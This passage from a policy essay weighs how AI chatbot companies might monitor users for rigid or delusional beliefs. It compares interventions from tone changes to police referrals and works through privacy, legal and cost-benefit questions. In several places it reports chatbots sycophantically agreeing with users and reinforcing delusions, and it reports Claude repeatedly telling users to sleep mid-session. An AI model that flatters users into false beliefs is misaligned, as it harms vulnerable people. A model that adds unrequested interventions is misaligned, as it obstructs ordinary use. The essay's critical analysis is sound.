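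Other changes in a user's life could have similar effects. A refugee may start writing in a new language halfway through the record, and scoring models can rate languages differently. A man the police have just stopped for the third time may dismiss reassurances he would have accepted a month earlier. In the Montreal study, patients who had lived in Canada for ten years or less had about six times the odds of having a psychosis diagnosis withdrawn. A personal baseline may be least reliable for people whose lives have recently changed.

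## Interventions after a flag and their cost to autonomy

How accurate a monitor needs to be depends on what the company does after a flag. If a monitor wrongly flagged Daniel, the hypothetical convert, he could probably forgive a chatbot that asked whether he was getting enough sleep. He would be less forgiving if the company called his parents or the police.

The table lists the main responses, roughly from least to most intrusive, as the man with the van might experience them.

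| Response | What he would notice | Who else would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tone | The chatbot agrees with him less | Nobody |
| Grounding question | It asks what else might explain the van, or what he can see around him | Nobody |
| Break reminder | A suggestion at two in the morning that he stop for the night | Nobody |
| Rerouting to another model | Perhaps nothing, or a cooler style of reply | Nobody |
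| Crisis banner | A helpline number beside the chat | Nobody, unless he calls |
| Human review | Nothing, unless the company then acts | A stranger at the company |
| Contact with a relative | His sister telephones | His sister and the reviewer |
| Call to police | Officers at his door | The police, and probably the neighbours |

As of December 2026, no chatbot company appears to intervene because a user has lost belief flexibility. Companies respond to signs of suicide, violence or acute distress, or to long sessions, so the evidence on which interventions work is indirect.

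### Responses within the chat

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to change its tone when a user seems delusional. In an example from its October 2025 announcement, a user writes that planes are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can steal thoughts. It then offers grounding steps, such as naming five things the user can see, and asks which part feels most frightening. OpenAI reports that in a sample of 677 from difficult mental health conversations, experts found 39 percent fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This measures the quality of the replies, and the announcement includes no data on whether users felt or reasoned better afterwards.

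The example would be hard to copy for the man with the van, because someone in a van can watch a house, while nothing in the sky can steal thoughts. A chatbot cannot tell whether anyone is watching from this van, so the most it can honestly do is ask what else might explain the van. This is close to the Maudsley question about alternative explanations.

The best-documented misfire is Anthropic's 2025 attempt to change Claude's tone by adding a "long conversation reminder" to its instructions during long conversations. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes parts of the reminder, which instructed Claude to skip flattery, evaluate the user's theories critically, and avoid reinforcing beliefs if it noticed signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality". Users could read these instructions in the log of Claude's reasoning, and one complained that every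 long conversation turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were.

Fitzgerald calls the reminder dehumanising surveillance and argues that it makes people doubt their own minds. The article is a polemic that relies on anecdotes, so it shows that some users felt Claude was treating them as ill but not how many. The reminder comes closer to a belief monitor than any other measure companies have used, because it had Claude judge a user's grip on reality. But its trigger was the length of the conversation, which reveals little about anyone's beliefs.

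Break reminders, which ChatGPT shows during long sessions, also depend on length and can misfire. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why Claude kept telling users to sleep. A reminder based on length would reach the man who writes about the van until three and also a nurse on the night shift, but a mistaken reminder causes only a moment's irritation.

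Rerouting drew more anger. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had first described such routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who objected to "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers" and thought adults should choose their own model.

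These complaints lasted. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted by theme roughly 57,000 posts from Keep4o, a campaign to preserve GPT-4o. About 10 percent were mainly about users' rights and AI governance, and interventions such as routing formed a separate theme. Campaigners' posts can't show how ordinary users felt, and many campaigners were mourning a model they liked rather than objecting to a judgment about their minds.

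Claude's users objected to an instruction they could read. Hiding safety measures, as Fitzgerald proposes, would avoid that complaint but raise the one ChatGPT's users had about a switch they couldn't see. Telling people in advance what the system looks for and what it does after a flag would probably annoy fewer of them than either approach.

Anthropic deliberately accepts some false alarms with its crisis banners. Its classifier also flags fiction about suicide, and the banner then lists helplines from a network covering more than 170 countries. A novelist can ignore it. Anthropic does not report how many people call a helpline after seeing the banner. A similar banner for fixed beliefs would have a further weakness, because it works only if users recognise that they need help, and some, like the man with the van who thinks he needs a security camera, do not.

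### Human review, relatives and the police

Human review is the first step at which another person learns what the user wrote. OpenAI's reviewers assess a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI says human review matters because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance. The company has not published how often its reviewers dismiss flags.

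In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the account may be paused after several such endings. "Fixating" describes how a person thinks as well as what they think about, so this trigger is more like a belief monitor than a list of banned requests is. Ending the chat may keep the chatbot from making things worse, but it also leaves the person alone with the thought.

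OpenAI involves relatives through two schemes. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert about acute distress. Adults can use Trusted Contact, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which works as follows:

1. The user names an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
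3. Trained reviewers look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no transcript.

OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect what someone is going through, and it has published no figures on errors or outcomes. The parental alerts may also miss many cases. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports a test by Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families. OpenAI disputed the findings. Not every prompt necessarily called for an alert, so the result can't be read as a sensitivity of 2 in 450.

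Trusted Contact would be harder to adapt to beliefs than it seems. A sister who is told that her sibling may be thinking of self-harm would know what to ask about, but an alert that he may have become less willing to consider that he is wrong would puzzle her, and most families could say the same of at least one relative.

OpenAI notifies the police when it judges that a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and no breakdown by outcome (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*), so nobody outside it can yet tell how many of the referrals concerned a real danger. A first report with more data is due in early 2027.

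A few of Anthropic's referrals are better known:

- In August 2026, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts that Anthropic called the police four days later. The man said he had been joking, and by early September he faced no charge. The American Prospect adds that Anthropic refused to show officers the messages themselves.
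- In September, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. She later said that she uses AI like a diary, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*.
- In South Korea, police visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat. They found no dangerous materials, as Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports.

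None of these three cases is a proven false alarm. A man who says he was joking may not have been, and an empty flat doesn't show that a threat was idle. Brinsa thinks Anthropic was right not to stay silent, but objects that it has published no threshold for calling the police. All three users had written explicit threats. A belief monitor would flag people who had threatened nobody, so it would give the police much less evidence to act on.

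### The case for intervening

People who lose insight into a delusion tend not to seek help, because nothing seems wrong with them as far as they can tell. The man with the van would call the police or an electrician before he called a doctor. Helplines, banners and settings that he has to switch on himself all depend on the insight he is losing. Any intervention therefore has to come from someone else, and the chatbot company may be the only one that knows about the problem if he has withdrawn from his friends.

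The harm can be irreversible. One of the nineteen people in the donated logs died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* describes a man who killed his elderly mother and then himself, believing that she was watching him and trying to poison him. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge after a mass shooting there. OpenAI had banned an account the previous June but not told the police.

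A company whose chatbot has agreed with a man every night for a month has already intervened in what he believes, so it has more standing to question his beliefs than a stranger who overhears a rigid opinion in a café. It would be odd for the company to worry about his autonomy only when someone proposes intervening in the other direction. Acting early may also respect his autonomy more than waiting does, because a question might be enough in the second week, whereas by the tenth his family may be considering hospitalizing him.

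I don't think any of the costs below defeats this argument for the mildest responses. The argument is weaker for severe responses because it starts from people we already know were ill or violent. The deaths in these cases show how much a correct intervention might be worth, but not how often a flag would have found the person in time. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already found the account but failed in what it did next.

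### What monitoring costs people

A monitor has to read everyone's conversations to flag a few. People use chatbots to try out thoughts they would not share with a friend, including ugly and foolish ones, and they may stop if they know that software is assessing how flexibly they hold their beliefs. Those with the most frightening thoughts have the most reason to stop.

If a chatbot stops talking to a flagged user, that could also lead to deaths. A comment on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a forum post, cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3 percent of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being prompted, that the chatbot had kept them from attempting suicide. The data date from late 2021, and people can't know for certain what they would otherwise have done. Still, any count of deaths linked to chatbots should be considered alongside the deaths they may have prevented.

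A stored score is also a kind of health record, whatever the company calls it. An employer, an insurer or a former spouse in a custody case could use a file showing that someone's flexibility fell by half in March. Governments could ask for it too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75. Mehta and colleagues' warning about stigma applies more strongly to a score with a person's name attached.

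The problem most specific to this monitor is that it can treat disagreement as a symptom. Suppose the company tells the man that he seems to have become less open to being wrong, and he answers that he hasn't. The illustrative score F counts that reply as inflexible, so his score falls. If he gets angry and lists his reasons, it falls further. Only agreeing would help him. Someone whom OpenAI bans for planning violence can argue on appeal that he planned none, but a judgment about how someone argues is much harder to appeal. At a minimum, the monitor should not score what users write about it.

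### Legal pressure from both sides

Most of the lawsuits so far accuse companies of doing too little. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* mentions the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and several suits by families against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. By February 2026, there were enough mental health cases involving ChatGPT that a court coordinated them in a single California proceeding, as OpenAI acknowledged. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged delusions.

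Attorneys general have also raised privacy concerns. When Character.AI went bankrupt, 42 of them moved to block the sale of its users' chats, TechSpot reported in November 2026. A buyer could run any classifier on those chats, including one for rigid beliefs.

Laws on health data limit what a company may infer about its users. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only when the person is incapable of consenting, and a user who can dispute a bill is probably capable. Washington State's My Health My Data Act expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by algorithm. HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, mostly binds health care providers and insurers,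 so it generally doesn't apply to consumer chatbots.

Apparently no court has ruled on whether a flexibility score counts as health data. A company could argue that the score measures a style of reasoning rather than health. That argument would be hard to defend if the company had validated the score against a psychiatric interview and used it to look for psychosis.

Together, these pressures encourage companies to protect themselves by reporting too many users or by not scoring them at all, regardless of what is good for the users. If a company scores its users and does nothing, a plaintiff could use the scores as evidence that it knew of the risk.

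### When a flag justifies acting

A simple rule connects a monitor's accuracy with the response it can justify. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of intervening when it is right, and C the cost of intervening when it is wrong. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

**act when p > C ÷ (B + C)**

A monitor with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would have a p of 5.9 percent at OpenAI's base rate, as calculated earlier. B must then be about 16 times C, because there are about 16 false alarms for every true one. The table lists the required ratio of B to C for other specificities.

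| Assumed specificity | Chance that a flag is right | How many times larger than the cost the benefit must be |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% | 79 |
| 99% | 5.9% | 16 |
| 99.9% | 39% | 1.6 |
| 99.99% | 86% | 0.16 |

A gentle question could plausibly be justified even when 16 healthy people are flagged for every person rightly flagged, because a mistaken question causes only a moment's annoyance. If the question helped only one in ten of the people rightly flagged, the benefit to each person helped would have to be 160 times as large as the annoyance to each healthy person. Sparing someone weeks of delusion is surely worth more than that. The case is weaker if the same thriller writer gets the question every week.

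Calling the police after a flag is almost certainly unjustified. Suppose, generously, that one in 1,000 of the people rightly flagged would otherwise kill someone, and that a police visit would prevent half of those killings. Among a million users, the monitor flags about 10,600 people, and visiting them all would prevent about 0.3 killings. That is roughly 34,000 visits for each killing prevented, including nearly 32,000 to people who had not lost any belief flexibility, and some of the visits would cause harm.

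B can also be negative. If police visit a man who believes he is under surveillance, they confirm the belief, and he may never confide in a chatbot or a doctor again. The visit then does harm even when the flag is correct, so no improvement in accuracy would justify it. An explicit threat may justify calling the police, but then the threat is the reason to call, and the flexibility score adds little.

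The rule as it stands omits a cost that falls on people the monitor never flags. For each true alarm, it has to score almost 1,600 users. If S is the cost to each of them of having their conversations graded, the condition at 99 percent specificity becomes:

**B > 16 × C + 1,590 × S**

When S is a hundredth of C, the benefit has to be about 32 times the harm of a mistaken intervention, instead of 16 times. S may be near zero for someone who asks only about recipes and large for a dissident. People who regard mental privacy as a right won't accept including it in this calculation. The rule also doesn't account for who is harmed, and false alarms may fall mostly on religious or cultural minorities.

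A mild response can provide information that makes a stronger one easier to justify. If flagged users answered a question about contradiction as the participants in Zhu and colleagues' study did, 82 percent of the true cases and 38 percent of the false alarms would give an inflexible answer. Among users who gave one, p would rise from 5.9 to about 12 percent, and the required ratio would drop from 16 to about 7. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because healthy people who are flagged are likely to be more stubborn than average. Even so, it makes sense to ask first and escalate only on new information, such as a week without sleep or a plan to confront the van's driver.

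### Alternatives that need no verdict on the user

Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* discusses whether protecting teenagers requires a tradeoff between safety and privacy. For delusions, at least part of this tradeoff seems avoidable.

The most obvious alternative to flagging users is to make chatbots less agreeable for everyone. This produces no false alarms, and it addresses the one-sided evidence that can make even a rational user overconfident. It would also protect people in a first episode, whom no one has any reason to monitor. Developers can test the change on replayed conversations, as DelusionEval does.

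A drawback of having a chatbot push back is that users like agreement. Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which an older Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5, which the company had trained to push back, corrected course 37 percent of the time, but testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. Anthropic reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5, which corrected course only 10 percent of the time. Both models did well on a different test of sycophancy, so the size of the trade-off depends on how it is measured.

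In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within about a week because users found its flattery unbearable. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in August many users had the opposite complaint about GPT-5, that it was "neutered" and had forgotten their rapport. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared 2,100 replies from three OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. It attributes the difference between generations to the balance of caution and engagement, not to a loss of empathy. If that is right, some users experience caution as coldness, and better phrasing might restore some of what they miss. More caution in risky conversations also need not make other conversations worse. When OpenAI added safety notes from earlier chats, it found no meaningful change in which replies users preferred in everyday conversations.

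*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who seek pushback by telling the chatbot to look for their blind spots, giving it a more critical persona, or wording their questions without revealing the answer they want. A company could offer a setting that makes the chatbot more critical. But asking for criticism is a sign of flexibility, so the setting would mostly attract people who need it least. A less agreeable default would still matter for everyone else.

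Opt-in monitoring suits people who know that they are at risk. A woman with bipolar disorder could, while well, describe her early signs and name her sister as the person to call. She would have consented to having her conversations read, to the inferences drawn from them and to the call, which removes most of the objections above. A larger share of alarms would also be correct. If 1 percent of those who enrolled had the problem, about half of the alarms would be right, as in the higher-risk group considered earlier, so the benefit of a correct alarm would need to be only slightly larger than the harm of a false one.

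Trusted Contact shows that a company can build such a scheme, but users can remove their contact whenever they like, so the woman could delete her sister just as she began to distrust her. She might agree in advance to a week's delay before a removal takes effect. An opt-in scheme would also miss people like the man with the van, who would probably never enrol.

A company could also show the result only to the user, preferably by quoting their own messages instead of giving a score. The chatbot could put "Could this be a coincidence?" from the first week beside "Everything confirms it" from the fourth and ask what had changed. The user could then judge the change for themselves and explain it if they had good reasons. A score such as "your flexibility is 11 percent" would sound like a diagnosis, though it would rest on only a handful of replies. No one appears to have tested this kind of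 comparison. Seeing the old message might lead the user to doubt the belief, or to conclude that someone had been keeping a file on them. That conclusion would be partly true unless the comparison ran on the user's own device and the company kept no copy.
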